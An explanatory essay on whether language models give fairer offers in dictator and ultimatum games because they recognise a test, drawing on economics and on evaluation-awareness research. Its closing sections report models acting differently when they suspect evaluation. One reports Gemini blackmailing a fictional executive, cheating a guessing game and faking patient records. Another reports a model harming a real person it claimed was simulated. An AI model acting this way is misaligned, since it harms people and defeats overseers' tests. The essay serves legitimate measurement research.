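# Do language models act fairer in bargaining games because they recognise a test?

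## The bargaining games, what they measure, and what it means to recognise a test

Large language models increasingly make decisions on people's behalf, including how to divide money between two parties. To measure how fairly a model treats the other side, researchers use two games from experimental economics, the dictator game and the ultimatum game. Economists have run both with human subjects for decades, so a model's offers can be compared with people's. But the games are so well known that they probably appear many times in a model's training text. The model may therefore treat the request as a test, and may then tailor its answer to what the tester would approve of. Its offer would then be poor evidence of how it bargains in ordinary work.

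### The two games

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has no power over the result. Suppose Anna has $10 to divide with Ben, a stranger she will never meet. If she cares only about money, she keeps all of it, and her offer (the share that goes to the other player, from 0 to 1) is 0. Most people give something. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) puts the typical human offer at 0.2 to 0.3. A 2011 meta-analysis by Engel found an average of about 0.28, with 36 per cent of dictators giving nothing. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one re-analysis of Engel's work, which found it robust except for how it coded experiments in which the dictator could also take money.

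In the ultimatum game, Anna proposes how to split $10 with Ben. If Ben accepts, both receive what she proposed, and if he rejects, both get nothing. If both care only about money, Ben will accept $1 rather than get nothing, so Anna offers $1 and keeps $9. Game theorists call this outcome the subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is the best available at every point of the game. Real players behave differently. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), collected 875 offers from earlier experiments. Of these, 71 per cent were between 40 and 50 per cent of the total, about 4 per cent were below 20 per cent, and practically none exceeded half. Responders, the players in Ben's role, often reject low offers, although they lose money by doing so.

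A selfish player may still offer 0.4 in the ultimatum game. Suppose Anna is dividing $10 and thinks Ben would accept $1 three times in ten and $4 nine times in ten. Offering $1 earns her an average of 0.3 × $9 = $2.70, while offering $4 earns her 0.9 × $6 = $5.40. If she is selfish, she therefore offers $4. In the dictator game, where Ben can't reject the offer, she gives nothing. Kind and selfish proposers can look alike in the ultimatum game, but the dictator game separates them. Economists therefore treat the dictator's gift as non-strategic and the extra amount offered in the ultimatum game as a way to reduce the risk of rejection. This interpretation assumes that players respond only to the payoffs described, but a player that recognises a test may also respond to being tested.

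### A formula for inequality aversion

Fehr and Schmidt also proposed the formula that most of this literature uses for inequality aversion, a willingness to give up payoff in order to avoid unequal outcomes. For a player with payoff x₁ facing another player with payoff x₂, it reads:

U₁ = x₁ − α · max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β · max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

U₁ is how much the player values the outcome. Only one of the two penalties applies at a time. The weight on being behind is α, and the weight on being ahead is β. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead (β ≤ α). They keep β between 0 and 1, because someone with β = 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead. They set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 would give up one dollar to reduce a richer opponent's payoff by $1.25.

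The formula yields a definite prediction for the dictator game. Set the sum at 1 and let the dictator give a share s of no more than half. She keeps 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s, so that

U = (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)s

Giving raises U only if 2β − 1 is positive, which means β must exceed 0.5. With β = 0.3, keeping everything is worth 0.7 to her and an equal split is worth 0.5, so she gives nothing. With β = 0.6, keeping everything is worth 0.4 and an equal split is still worth 0.5, so she gives half. At exactly 0.5, she is indifferent between giving any amount from nothing to half. She never gives more than half, whatever β is, because that would cost her money and leave her with less than the other player.

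Fehr and Schmidt admit that human data contradict this all-or-nothing pattern. In one experiment they cite, about 60 per cent of dictators gave something between nothing and half. They propose a penalty that grows faster as the lead widens. If it grows with the square of the lead, a dictator with β = 0.5 gives 0.25.

In the ultimatum game, the offer also depends on the responder's α. A responder accepts a share s below half only if s − α(1 − 2s) is at least zero, so s must be at least α / (1 + 2α). For α = 0.75, that threshold is 0.3. A proposer who knows this threshold and whose own β is below 0.5 offers 0.3 if the responder can reject the offer, and 0 otherwise.

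Ultimatum offers alone are therefore weak evidence about β. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless estimates β for language models from their average ultimatum offers, and quotes typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. Under the linear formula, a dictator with a β of 0.2 to 0.3 would give nothing, yet people give about a quarter on average, because that average combines selfish and generous people. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City have also estimated parameters for models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) instead puts one weight, between −1 and 1, on the size of the payoff gap, with negative values representing a taste for inequality. It separately models how imperfectly a player turns preferences into choices.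 That separation seems useful for language models, because an odd offer may reflect a preference or a mistake.

### What models offer in the plain games

A model receives each game as a few lines of text. The ultimatum game prompts reproduced in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) make the model the proposer, give it $100 to divide with another player, and state that both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. The model must answer with a single whole number. The prompts give no reason for the division and no information about the other player, so the model has little to base its offer on except what it has learned about games of this kind.

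*Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (Leng and Yuan, 2023) examined eight GPT, Llama and Mistral models, all now old, and found that most made choices that self-interest alone would not explain. Models made more generous choices when their written reasoning mentioned fairness or altruism.

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) is the fullest recent study of the ultimatum game. It tested six models with sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a human, and its opponent was either a human or another AI. Each combination ran 50 times (100 in the first runs), always from a fresh start. The average share offered was 0.08 for GPT-5 mini (close to the selfish prediction), 0.23 for Gemma 3, 0.33 for a DeepSeek-R1 model, 0.44 for the larger Llama, 0.62 for Mistral 7B and 0.68 for the smaller Llama.

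Offers varied widely around those averages. Each tenfold rise in the stake lowered the offer by 0.05 to 0.13 in four of the models, raised it by about 0.06 in Gemma, and did not change it in GPT-5 mini. Four models offered more to a human than to an AI, while Gemma offered a human about 0.24 less. The larger Llama's offers varied most, from roughly 0.92 when it played for itself against another AI to about 0.20 when it advised a person.

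Inequality aversion, as Fehr and Schmidt define it, cannot produce offers above half, and people almost never make them. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that they come from the training stage in which human ratings steer a model towards being a helpful assistant, though they did not test this. The models mostly justified these offers by the risk of rejection. Mistral, for example, recommended keeping $1 of $10 and giving away $9 to be sure of a result above zero. That is far more than a proposer should need to give, since the larger Llama asked for only 0.10 on average as a responder.

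Araujo and Uhlig also consider a "Parrot Mode", in which a model copies answers from the experimental literature. They conclude from the reasons the models gave that it plays little or no part. That conclusion looks weak, because a fair number of the answers used game-theoretic terms, sometimes wrongly, and Araujo and Uhlig themselves warn that a stated reason does not reliably show how a model arrived at its offer.

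Telling strategy from kindness requires both games. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) ran both on ten models. They used five stakes from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees, told the model that it already owned either nothing or 493 rupees, and asked 150 times in each condition. They took the wording from an earlier experiment with villagers in northeast India. The table gives simple averages of the figures for the five stakes.

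| Model | Dictator game | Ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Only the upper five models offered more when the other player could reject. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five fail to understand the strategic difference between the games. This may be right for some of them, but the prompts allow another explanation. Both versions tell the player that offering the minimum earns the most money, though the ultimatum version adds the condition that the responder also wants only money. Kimi K1.5 offered exactly one rupee in every ultimatum game over 20 rupees, the smallest positive offer and the one recommended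 in the instructions. In the dictator game it gave away about a third, despite similar advice. A player who had merely overlooked the veto would have offered similar amounts in both games.

The dictator gifts are also unstable, which makes them hard to treat as a measure of kindness. GPT-5.1 gave 0.46 of 20 rupees, 0.13 of 2,000 and 0.47 of 200,000, while its ultimatum offers stayed between 0.42 and 0.50. Someone who tested it only at 2,000 rupees would conclude that its ultimatum offers were mostly strategic, but at 200,000 rupees its dictator gifts and ultimatum offers were nearly equal.

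The prompt's wording mattered about as much as the game did. Every prompt began by asking the model to respond as if it were human. Repeating that request at the end of the ultimatum prompt raised offers by an estimated 0.30 for Kimi K1.5 and 0.21 for Opus 4.1, and lowered them by 0.07 for Sonnet 4.5. The human benchmark also depends on the instructions, since the villagers, who read the same advice about minimum offers, offered an average of only 0.19, less than half of what people usually offer.

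Some model names in the table are also uncertain, because Polachek and colleagues list an Opus 4.5 identifier for Opus 4.1 and a GPT-5 identifier for GPT-5.1. They finished collecting data in January 2026, so the table does not cover models released since.

### Recognising the game, recognising the test, guessing its purpose

People mean different things when they say a model "knows it is a test", and the differences affect what the model then offers.

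Game recognition means that the model identifies the problem as a known game and can recall what researchers have written about it. In an invented example, a model might reason, "This is the ultimatum game, and proposers usually offer around 40 per cent." Someone could reason like this while helping a student with homework, without thinking about an evaluation.

Test recognition means that the model takes the situation to be an evaluation or an experiment, which the literature calls evaluation awareness. A model might reason, "Nobody hands a stranger $100 to divide like this, so I am probably under evaluation." It can reach this conclusion without knowing which game it is playing, for example because the names and sums in a purchasing task look made up. When the model writes the thought down, researchers call this verbalised awareness. How often models recognise bargaining games as tests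 is an empirical question, and a model that doesn't mention a test in its written reasoning may still have recognised one.

Perceived purpose is what the model thinks the test is for. A model that recognises a test might reason, "They want to see whether I treat others fairly, so I should offer half," or "They want to see whether I can solve the game, so I should offer the minimum." The same recognition can therefore lead to different offers, depending on the purpose the model perceives.

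Polachek and colleagues print two pieces of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in which all of this occurs together. The reasoning names the ultimatum game and includes the point that offers below 20 per cent often fail. The longer piece also considers whether the experiment is testing if participants follow the advice in the instructions, and whether the user wants to see that the model understands the game-theoretic solution. It goes back and forth between 1 rupee and 10, then breaks off at "Maybe 5." These two examples come from 3,000 ultimatum answers by that model, so they cannot show how common such reasoning is. The opening lines of the prompt also announced a study of decision-making, so the model did not have to infer that it was in an experiment.

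### The confound

An offer in a game is evidence about ordinary behaviour only if the model would make the same offer without thinking that it was under test. Suppose that a model offers A when it takes a situation for a test and B when it does not, with the payoffs the same in both cases. If it recognises the test in a fraction p of the runs, and the runs are otherwise alike, the average that a researcher records is

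p · A + (1 − p) · B = B + p · (A − B)

B is what the researcher wants to know, and p · (A − B) is the error. A model that offers 0.5 when it recognises a test and 0.3 when it doesn't, and that recognises the test half the time, will show an average of 0.4. A high rate of recognition doesn't by itself prove that the measurement is wrong, because if A equals B, the error is zero even when the model recognises every test. Estimating the error therefore requires evidence on both p and A − B, which come from different kinds of experiment.

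Experiments on people have a version of this problem, called a demand effect, in which subjects change their behaviour because of what they guess the experimenter wants. When economists ran dictator games in which not even the experimenter could tell who had given what, gifts fell by about half. Some of the apparent kindness in the laboratory may therefore depend on who is watching. Unlike those subjects, a language model has probably been trained on texts about the experiments, the theory and the arguments over both.

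The offers reported by Araujo and Uhlig and by Polachek and colleagues come from real bargaining games, but neither group compared runs in which a model recognised a test with runs in which it did not, so A − B cannot be calculated from their data. Most research on test recognition concerns safety evaluations, in which testers look for dangerous or deceptive conduct. It is uncertain whether those findings apply to dividing $10.

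Researchers could expect A − B to be positive if they think models have learned to look generous when someone is judging them. They could also expect its sign to depend on the test's perceived purpose, with models giving more when the game seems to be a test of ethics and less when it seems to be a test of game theory. The most sceptical researchers could reject the subtraction itself. If a model's offer shifts with the stake, the opponent and one repeated sentence, there may be no stable B. Recognition of a test would then be one more feature of the prompt that affects the offer, not a distortion of a fixed preference.

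## The view that models give more when they think they are being tested

On one view, a model offers more when it believes the game is a test, because its generosity is meant for the tester. A − B is then positive, and the model's average offer overstates how fairly it would treat the other side in ordinary work.

### The argument from training

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human judgements. People compare answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Raters probably prefer answers that sound considerate, so the model should learn to give them.

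In a bare dictator game, a model is free to give generously, because no debt, past work or employer's money limits what it can give. A reader who wonders why anyone would ask for such a division will probably conclude that the asker wants to see how fair the answer is. Most people would approve of half, and the model loses nothing by offering it. If the same model is buying office chairs for a company, it may concede much less, because the prompt gives it a job to do and nothing suggests that anyone is judging its fairness.

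The argument fails if raters did not favour generosity in particular, if the model does not interpret the game as a test of its fairness, or if it does but makes the same offer it would have made anyway.

Some results from bargaining games fit the argument. The models Leng and Yuan tested chose more generously when their reasoning mentioned fairness, and Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training on human ratings led models to offer more than half. Supporters can also cite games in which models offered less when the game was disguised, and safety evaluations in which models behaved better when they believed they were being tested. But the most detailed evidence that being studied increases generosity comes from experiments on people.

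### What scrutiny does to people

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argue that laboratory games tend to make people look kinder than they are in many real markets. They write a person's utility as the sum of two parts:

U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

W is the value of the money, and M is the moral cost or benefit of the choice. Each part depends on the letters in brackets: a is the action, v the stakes, n the strength of the social norm against the action, and s the scrutiny it receives. If the most profitable choice also looks selfish, more scrutiny raises its moral cost, so people are less likely to choose it.

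Suppose Anna is dividing $10 with Ben and values each dollar at 1. Keeping everything feels wrong to her, which lowers its value by 2 when she is alone and by 5 when an experimenter is watching. Giving Ben $3 doesn't feel wrong, so it is worth 7 to her either way. When she is alone, she keeps everything, because that is worth 8. When she is watched, keeping everything is worth only 5, so she gives Ben $3, even though his situation is the same.

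Levitt and List support the model with experiments that varied the scrutiny. In one, 22 of 48 dictators (46 per cent) gave at least $3 of $10 under ordinary conditions, but only 12 of 77 (16 per cent) did so when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Levitt and List note that data from two other teams cast doubt on this result. They also cite an experiment in which 88 per cent of dictators gave something when the computer screen showed a pair of eyes, compared with 55 per cent when it did not. Later experiments have not reliably reproduced that effect.

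Their example of sports-card dealers is closer to the question about models, because it compares the same group of traders in the laboratory and at work. In the laboratory, dealers who were offered more supplied better cards, although the rules did not require them to. List then sent buyers to a sports-card show, where the dealers did not know anyone was recording their behaviour. There, price and quality were only weakly related, unless the buyer could have the card graded and might come back. The dealers' fairness in the laboratory therefore did not predict well how they treated one-off customers.

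Other results suggest that simply being asked puts pressure on people to give. Levitt and List describe people who had never donated to particular charities but gave them 60 per cent of their money in an experiment. In another experiment, subjects could leave the dictator game before playing it. Many who would otherwise have shared chose to leave, and some paid to do so.

### Giving when taking is allowed

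The choices a player is allowed to make can create the same pressure. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave each player $5 and the dictator another $5. In the first version, the dictator could give away up to $5. The other versions also let the dictator take money from the other player.

| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave | Average transfer |
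|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Fehr and Schmidt's formula does not predict this drop in giving. A dictator who gives an amount g ends with 10 − g and the other player with 5 + g, so the dictator is ahead by 5 − 2g. As long as the dictator is ahead,

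U = (10 − g) − β(5 − 2g) = (10 − 5β) + (2β − 1)g

Taking counts as a negative g. A dictator with β above 0.5 gives $2.50, which leaves both players with the same amount, whether or not the rules allow taking. A dictator with β below 0.5 gives nothing in the first version and takes as much as possible in the others. The option to take should therefore change what selfish dictators do but not the share of dictators who give, yet that share fell from 71 to 10 per cent.

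List speculatively suggests that people infer from the options which social norm applies. In the standard game, giving nothing is the most selfish choice, so a gift seems expected. Once taking is possible, a dictator who gives nothing has shown some restraint. Many dictators left money they could have taken, so List doesn't conclude that people are simply selfish. When both players had first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity, about two thirds of dictators neither gave nor took.

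Bardsley found a similar pattern before List did. In one of his versions, as List describes it, the dictator could give up to seven units or take up to two. Bardsley concludes in *Dictator game giving* (2008) that gifts in the standard game do not reveal a concern for others independent of the environment, and that they may be an artefact of experimentation.

All of List's subjects knew that they were in an experiment, so his results cannot show how that knowledge affects behaviour. They do support an earlier step in the argument, that players can infer from a bare game which kind of behaviour is being judged. Researchers could easily add a taking option to the prompts for models. A sharp fall in gifts would suggest that the standard prompt had encouraged giving, though a model might also be reproducing List's results with people.

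### People who did not know they were in an experiment

Winking and Mizer (2013) hid the experiment from the players. They ran it in Las Vegas, where a stranger leaving town could believably give away casino chips because he would soon have little use for them. As Kurzban recounts in *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, one assistant stood near a bus stop, apparently busy on the phone. Another approached a person waiting alone, said he was late for a ride to the airport, and offered them $20 in chips. He also told some people that they could split the chips with the man nearby however they wanted. None of the 60 people in these two conditions gave away any chips.

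In a third condition, the researchers openly asked people from the same bus stops to take part in a study. Most of them shared some chips, according to *Winking and Mizer (2013) on a Field Experiment with the Dictator Game* (2016), a summary of the experiment. Kurzban attributes all giving in dictator games to people knowing that they are in an experiment, although he warns against making too much of one study of one population.

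The conditions also differed in ways other than whether people knew they were in an experiment. In the open study, subjects divided their chips between envelopes marked KEEP and GIVE, and the researcher explained that a random person at a bus stop would later receive the second envelope. The method section, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Are all dictator game results artifacts*, also describes fake chips that made the two envelopes feel alike, so that the researcher could not tell how much anyone had given. In the hidden version, a person who wanted to share had to start a conversation with a stranger, and had about 30 seconds to do so before the researchers revealed the experiment. Readers in that discussion suggested that shyness alone could have stopped people from sharing. Guido Biele similarly objected, in a comment on Decision Science News, that a laboratory game explicitly introduces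 a second person who could share the money, while the man at the bus stop had no such role.

The fake chips also make it harder to attribute the gifts to a watching experimenter, since people gave even though the researcher would not learn what they had done. They may have wanted to see themselves as generous, or felt that an envelope marked GIVE ought to contain something. The second explanation matters more for a language model than the fear of being caught keeping everything, because it requires only a cue in the situation.

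A field experiment in the Netherlands had the opposite result. Stoop (2013) used transparent envelopes of cash that seemed to have been delivered to the wrong address, and found equally high levels of pro-social behaviour whether or not people knew about the experiment. The results may differ because people see passing on a misdelivered envelope as returning someone's property, but see sharing casino chips as an optional kindness. Together, the two field experiments suggest that the effect of awareness varies widely between settings.

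### When people know the hypothesis

Direct evidence also shows that people can know what an experiment is testing without changing their behaviour. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) repeated five kinds of online survey experiment with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers expected to find. If people try to please experimenters, this should have increased the expected effects, but the effects did not change. Even paying participants to respond as the researchers expected did not consistently shift their answers in that direction.

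A subject who guesses the purpose of an experiment will not necessarily act on it. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) draws on a framework in which a participant must know the hypothesis, want to comply with it, and have a strategy for doing so. In survey experiments, the strategy is often hard to find. For example, a participant who sees one résumé, with one name at the top, has to work out which rating would move the average gap between two groups in the predicted direction. The strategy is easier to find in a dictator game, where a participant who wants to look fair can give more.

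Mummolo and Peterson also tested whether knowing a study's purpose changed the difference between two groups, whereas a dictator game's fairness score measures how much people give. Suppose that participants rate one applicant 6 and another 5, and that awareness makes everyone a point more generous. The ratings become 7 and 6, and the difference is still 1. In a dictator game, the whole shift would appear in the score. All the participants also knew that they were in a study, and the researchers varied only what some of them knew about its purpose. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how people behave when they don't suspect a study at all. None of the five designs, which included tests on news choice, foreign policy and welfare, asked anyone to split money.

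The null result may also have occurred because participants weren't paying attention. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a blog post, reports this objection from a researcher named Sood. Participants who skimmed the statement of the hypothesis could hardly act on it. A language model processes every word of a short prompt, so the human result may understate how strongly a stated purpose would affect a model.

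Researchers who study people are fairly relaxed about this problem. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and judge that good design is normally enough, and that bounding methods work well where doubts remain. For example, an experimenter might tell one group that she expects large gifts and another that she expects small ones, then treat the two averages as limits on the average she would get without any hint. This is easy to do with a model, but the limits hold only if the explicit hints influence the model more than whatever it had already inferred about what the experimenter wants.

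### What researchers have measured in models

The evidence on models comes from a personality questionnaire and a debate. In 2024, Salecha and colleagues gave a standard personality questionnaire to several models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, and varied how many questions a model saw at once. A page of questions about things like enjoying parties is much easier to recognise as a personality test than a single question is. As the number of questions rose, the models' answers moved towards traits people find desirable, such as being more outgoing and less neurotic. GPT-4's scores moved by about 1.2 standard deviations of human scores, a very large change.

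That result supports the idea that a model can infer that it is being assessed and answer more favourably without anyone telling it to. But the models are now old, and the result is based on how they described themselves. A model could describe itself as agreeable, which concedes nothing to another player, and still offer 0.1 in an ultimatum game.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, told a newer model directly whether anyone was observing it. Four GPT-5.2 agents debated for ten rounds whether artificial intelligence is conscious. The researchers ran 100 debates, 20 under each of five sets of instructions. In the first set, they told the agents that university researchers were monitoring and evaluating the session. In the second, they described the same monitoring without naming the university. In the third, they said an automated AI auditor was the only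 observer. In the last two, they said nobody was monitoring the session, but they described it as isolated in one and said university researchers were the intended audience in the other.

Their main measure was how much vocabulary variety, the proportion of different words, rose between the first round and the last. It rose by about 25 per cent with university observers, 24 per cent with unnamed ones, 22 per cent with the AI auditor, 21 per cent in isolation and 18 per cent with the passive audience. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the gap between university observers and the passive audience was statistically significant. The difference between monitored and isolated sessions, the most direct test of observation, was not significant. Messages were slightly longer for the passive audience, averaging 1,239 characters against about 1,200 elsewhere, and emotional tone did not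 differ detectably between conditions.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also report that they ran four of these conditions twice, and that the two averages for each condition were never more than half a point apart. They treat this as a sign of reliability, but the agreement is surprisingly close. With 20 debates per condition and so much variation between debates, chance alone should typically separate two averages by one or two points.

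They conclude that a model under audit is in a sense performing for the auditor, and they connect the AI auditor's weaker effect with training on human feedback. This connection is a conjecture, because they did not compare models with and without such training. Their instructions for the university condition told the agents that researchers were evaluating their "ethical alignment", but the measured change was still in style.

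Salecha and colleagues measured how models described themselves, and Covas and Hidalgo Toledo measured vocabulary, message length and tone. Together, the two experiments make it plausible that models respond to signs of assessment. But neither measured offers, so they give no estimate of A − B for a bargaining game.

### Which parts of the mechanism a model could share

People who give in a laboratory usually lose real money, while a model loses nothing, but this difference may matter less than it seems because people also give when the money is imaginary. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2024), in *Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games*, asked 1,195 people online to split £1 with another participant. Some would receive the money, some had a one-in-ten chance of receiving it, and the rest knew that it was hypothetical. Average gifts did not differ significantly between the groups. Hypothetical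 payoffs therefore don't by themselves make a dictator game meaningless, at least at small stakes. This may not hold for models, however, because people have experience of spending and saving real money, whereas models have only text about it.

Concern for reputation seems harder to apply to models. A human subject may worry about what the experimenter thinks, and may meet other subjects again. A model usually starts each conversation afresh, with no reputation to protect. But Levitt and List's account does not require anyone to expect a future benefit. They use it to explain why diners tip in restaurants they will never visit again, and they note that people may bring habits from repeated dealings to a one-off game. Training could give a model similar habits. If raters rewarded considerate answers many thousands of times, the model could keep giving them in conversations that nobody will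 rate.

Such a habit would raise offers, but it would not necessarily create a gap between tests and ordinary work. If raters rewarded consideration everywhere, the model should be considerate in both settings, and A would equal B. The view is right only if training made the model's generosity depend on signs that it is being judged. Developers could cause this by accident if they trained the model to answer questions about fairness in one set of exercises and to get good results for a user in another.

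A model might offer half in a bare game and bargain hard in a purchase because it follows different norms in each situation, not because it suspects a test. In Levitt and List's formula, a change in norms is a change in n, and a response to being observed is a change in s. Either could lower the offer when a researcher replaces the game with a realistic task. To separate them, the researcher would have to keep the task the same and change only whether the model believes it is being tested.

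Changing that belief is difficult even with people. Levitt and List warn that elaborate guarantees of anonymity may suggest to subjects that the experimenter wants them to behave badly. Telling a model that nobody is monitoring the session has the same weakness, since people rarely say this to someone doing ordinary work. The model may become more suspicious that it is being tested, and the researcher would then be comparing two conditions in which it suspects a test.

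In its simplest form, the argument also predicts too much generosity. If a model loses nothing by offering half and wins approval for it, a model that recognises a dictator game as a test should offer half every time. Yet DeepSeek-R1 and Opus 4.1 gave almost nothing in Polachek and colleagues' openly announced study. The prompts included advice about minimum offers, and both models may have been seeking approval by showing that they had understood it. The prediction that recognising a test raises offers therefore holds only where the model thinks the tester wants generosity.

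## The view that recognising a test can also make models less generous

On another view, the effect of recognising a test depends on what the test appears to be for. A model that treats the game as a puzzle, a simulation or an economics exercise may therefore offer less than it otherwise would.

The formula for the confound then needs a separate term for each purpose. Suppose a model perceives an ethics test in a fraction p₁ of the runs and offers A₁, and perceives a puzzle in a fraction p₂ and offers A₂. In the remaining runs it suspects nothing and offers B. The average that a researcher records is

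B + p₁ · (A₁ − B) + p₂ · (A₂ − B)

Suppose a model offers a share of 0.3 when it doesn't recognise a test, 0.5 when it thinks it is taking an ethics test, and 0.1 when it thinks it is solving a puzzle. If it perceives each purpose in 40 per cent of the runs, the two effects cancel and the average offer is 0.3, even though recognition changed the offer in four runs out of five. A researcher who only compared aware runs with unaware ones could then find no difference and wrongly conclude that recognition doesn't matter. If the model instead perceives an ethics test in 60 per cent of the runs and a puzzle in 20 per cent, the average is 0.38. With those two percentages swapped, it is 0.22.

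The most detailed evidence for this view comes from safety evaluations of Google's Gemini, in which nobody divided any money.

### What Gemini did when it saw through a scenario

In 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team examined Gemini 3.1 Pro in three public evaluations that tempt the model to reach a goal by improper means. The team chose these evaluations because Gemini's results on them were striking.

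ODCV-Bench consists of 40 workplace tasks in which the goal conflicts with ethics. In one, the model looks after a clinic's patient records and must make them 100 per cent complete before an audit. Some data are missing, so the model must either invent them or let the clinic fail the audit. The team ran every task five times in each of two versions, for 400 runs in total.

In Secret Number, the model has 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024. After each wrong guess, a program replies "higher" or "lower", but 30 per cent of these replies are false. The model can cheat by opening the file that contains the number or by switching off the false replies. Both versions of the prompt forbid cheating, and one also allows the model to give up. The team ran each version 30 times.

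The team ran Agentic Misalignment 100 times. In it, the model plays Alex, an AI system at a fictional company. Alex learns from its emails that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. In the story, blackmail is the only way to stop him.

A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then read Gemini's full reasoning and scored it from 0 to 5 for "frame awareness", or awareness that the situation is not what it is presented as. This is broader than test recognition because it includes taking the scenario for a story or a role-play. The judge looked for signs that Gemini thought someone had designed the scenario for a purpose, and did not count phrases such as "the prompt says". The team treated a score of 2 or more as clear awareness. The judge also recorded what Gemini seemed to think the situation was, and separately rated how ethically it had acted. The team reviewed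 a large fraction of these ratings by hand and got similar results on a sample when GPT-5.4 was the judge.

Gemini acted unethically almost as often in runs where it was clearly aware of being tested as it did overall, but within those runs its behaviour varied with the situation it thought it was in. Two comparison models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, reliably refused to act unethically in all three evaluations.

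| What Gemini took the scenario for | How it reasoned | Unethical actions, compared with its overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial trap | Someone is baiting it into breaking a rule | It avoided them |
| Safety evaluation | Someone is testing its ethics | Fewer |
| Puzzle or capability challenge | The task has a clever intended solution | More |
| Simulation | Nothing has real consequences, so it should play along | More |

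Most of the aware runs were in the safety and puzzle categories, so the other two rows rest on fewer examples.

Gemini often compared the scenarios to "capture the flag" contests, in which hackers win by breaking into a system that the organisers set up for them. In one blackmail run, it reasoned that the puzzle's solution was "undeniably blackmailing Kyle", the executive. Recognising an ethics test did not always prevent misconduct. In one ODCV-Bench run, Gemini called the task "a classic AI ethics test" but still manipulated the data, describing the task as "an incredibly clever puzzle".

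The team has seen similar behaviour in Kimi K2.5 but has mainly tested Gemini. It also cites evidence that Claude Opus behaves better when it recognises a test, including experiments in which suppressing this awareness made misconduct more frequent. The direction of the effect may therefore depend on the model as well as on what it thinks the test is for.

### Whether the perceived purpose drives the behaviour

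The DeepMind team finds it plausible, but does not claim, that Gemini misbehaved because it saw the task as a puzzle. The team doubts that Gemini was inventing an excuse, since most safety evaluations score a model's actions, not its reasons.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a UK AI Security Institute investigation, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined an incident in which an Anthropic model acted against a real person during a security evaluation while stating that the person was simulated. They found that the model often supported this belief with invalid arguments, all of which favoured carrying on with its plan. This makes it more plausible that a model might decide to keep the money in a dictator game and only then excuse the choice by reasoning that it is just a game.

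The judge's instructions could also have produced part of the pattern in the table. When Gemini considered several interpretations, the judge had to record the one that Gemini effectively acted on. If Gemini mentioned both an ethics test and a puzzle and then cheated, the judge would probably record a puzzle, even if that interpretation had no influence on the decision. Differences between the tasks may also have contributed. In Secret Number, Gemini was told that the task measures algorithmic reasoning, so it had good reason to see a puzzle, and it may have cheated only because the answer was in a file it could open. However, the instructions for rating ethics allowed for any plausible interpretation of the task, which should have improved the ratings of the puzzle runs.

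The study also doesn't show how Gemini behaves when it takes a scenario at face value, so B in the formula is still unknown. The table compares each category with all of Gemini's runs, including the aware ones. Many other runs contained faint signs of suspicion, and the team warns that Gemini may have acted on suspicions it never stated.

Results from a safety evaluation of models that control simulated robots are more mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), the three open-weight models acted unsafely less often when their reasoning suggested that they suspected an evaluation. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rates were 24 per cent with suspicion and 39 per cent without it. These averages fit the view that awareness improves behaviour. But in one hazardous pouring task, a model recognised the evaluation and misjudged its purpose. It considered that the correct response might be to refuse, then reasoned that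 "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured.

### Why a test result may not even set a limit

The DeepMind team argues that a test doesn't establish a minimum rate of misbehaviour if evaluation awareness can make behaviour worse as well as better. Testers who worry about awareness often assume that it can only improve behaviour. If so, a model that misbehaves in 10 per cent of test runs should misbehave at least that often in similar situations that it doesn't recognise as tests. But if awareness can also make behaviour worse, some of the 10 per cent may come from runs in which the model thought it was solving a puzzle, and the rate in ordinary use could be lower or higher.

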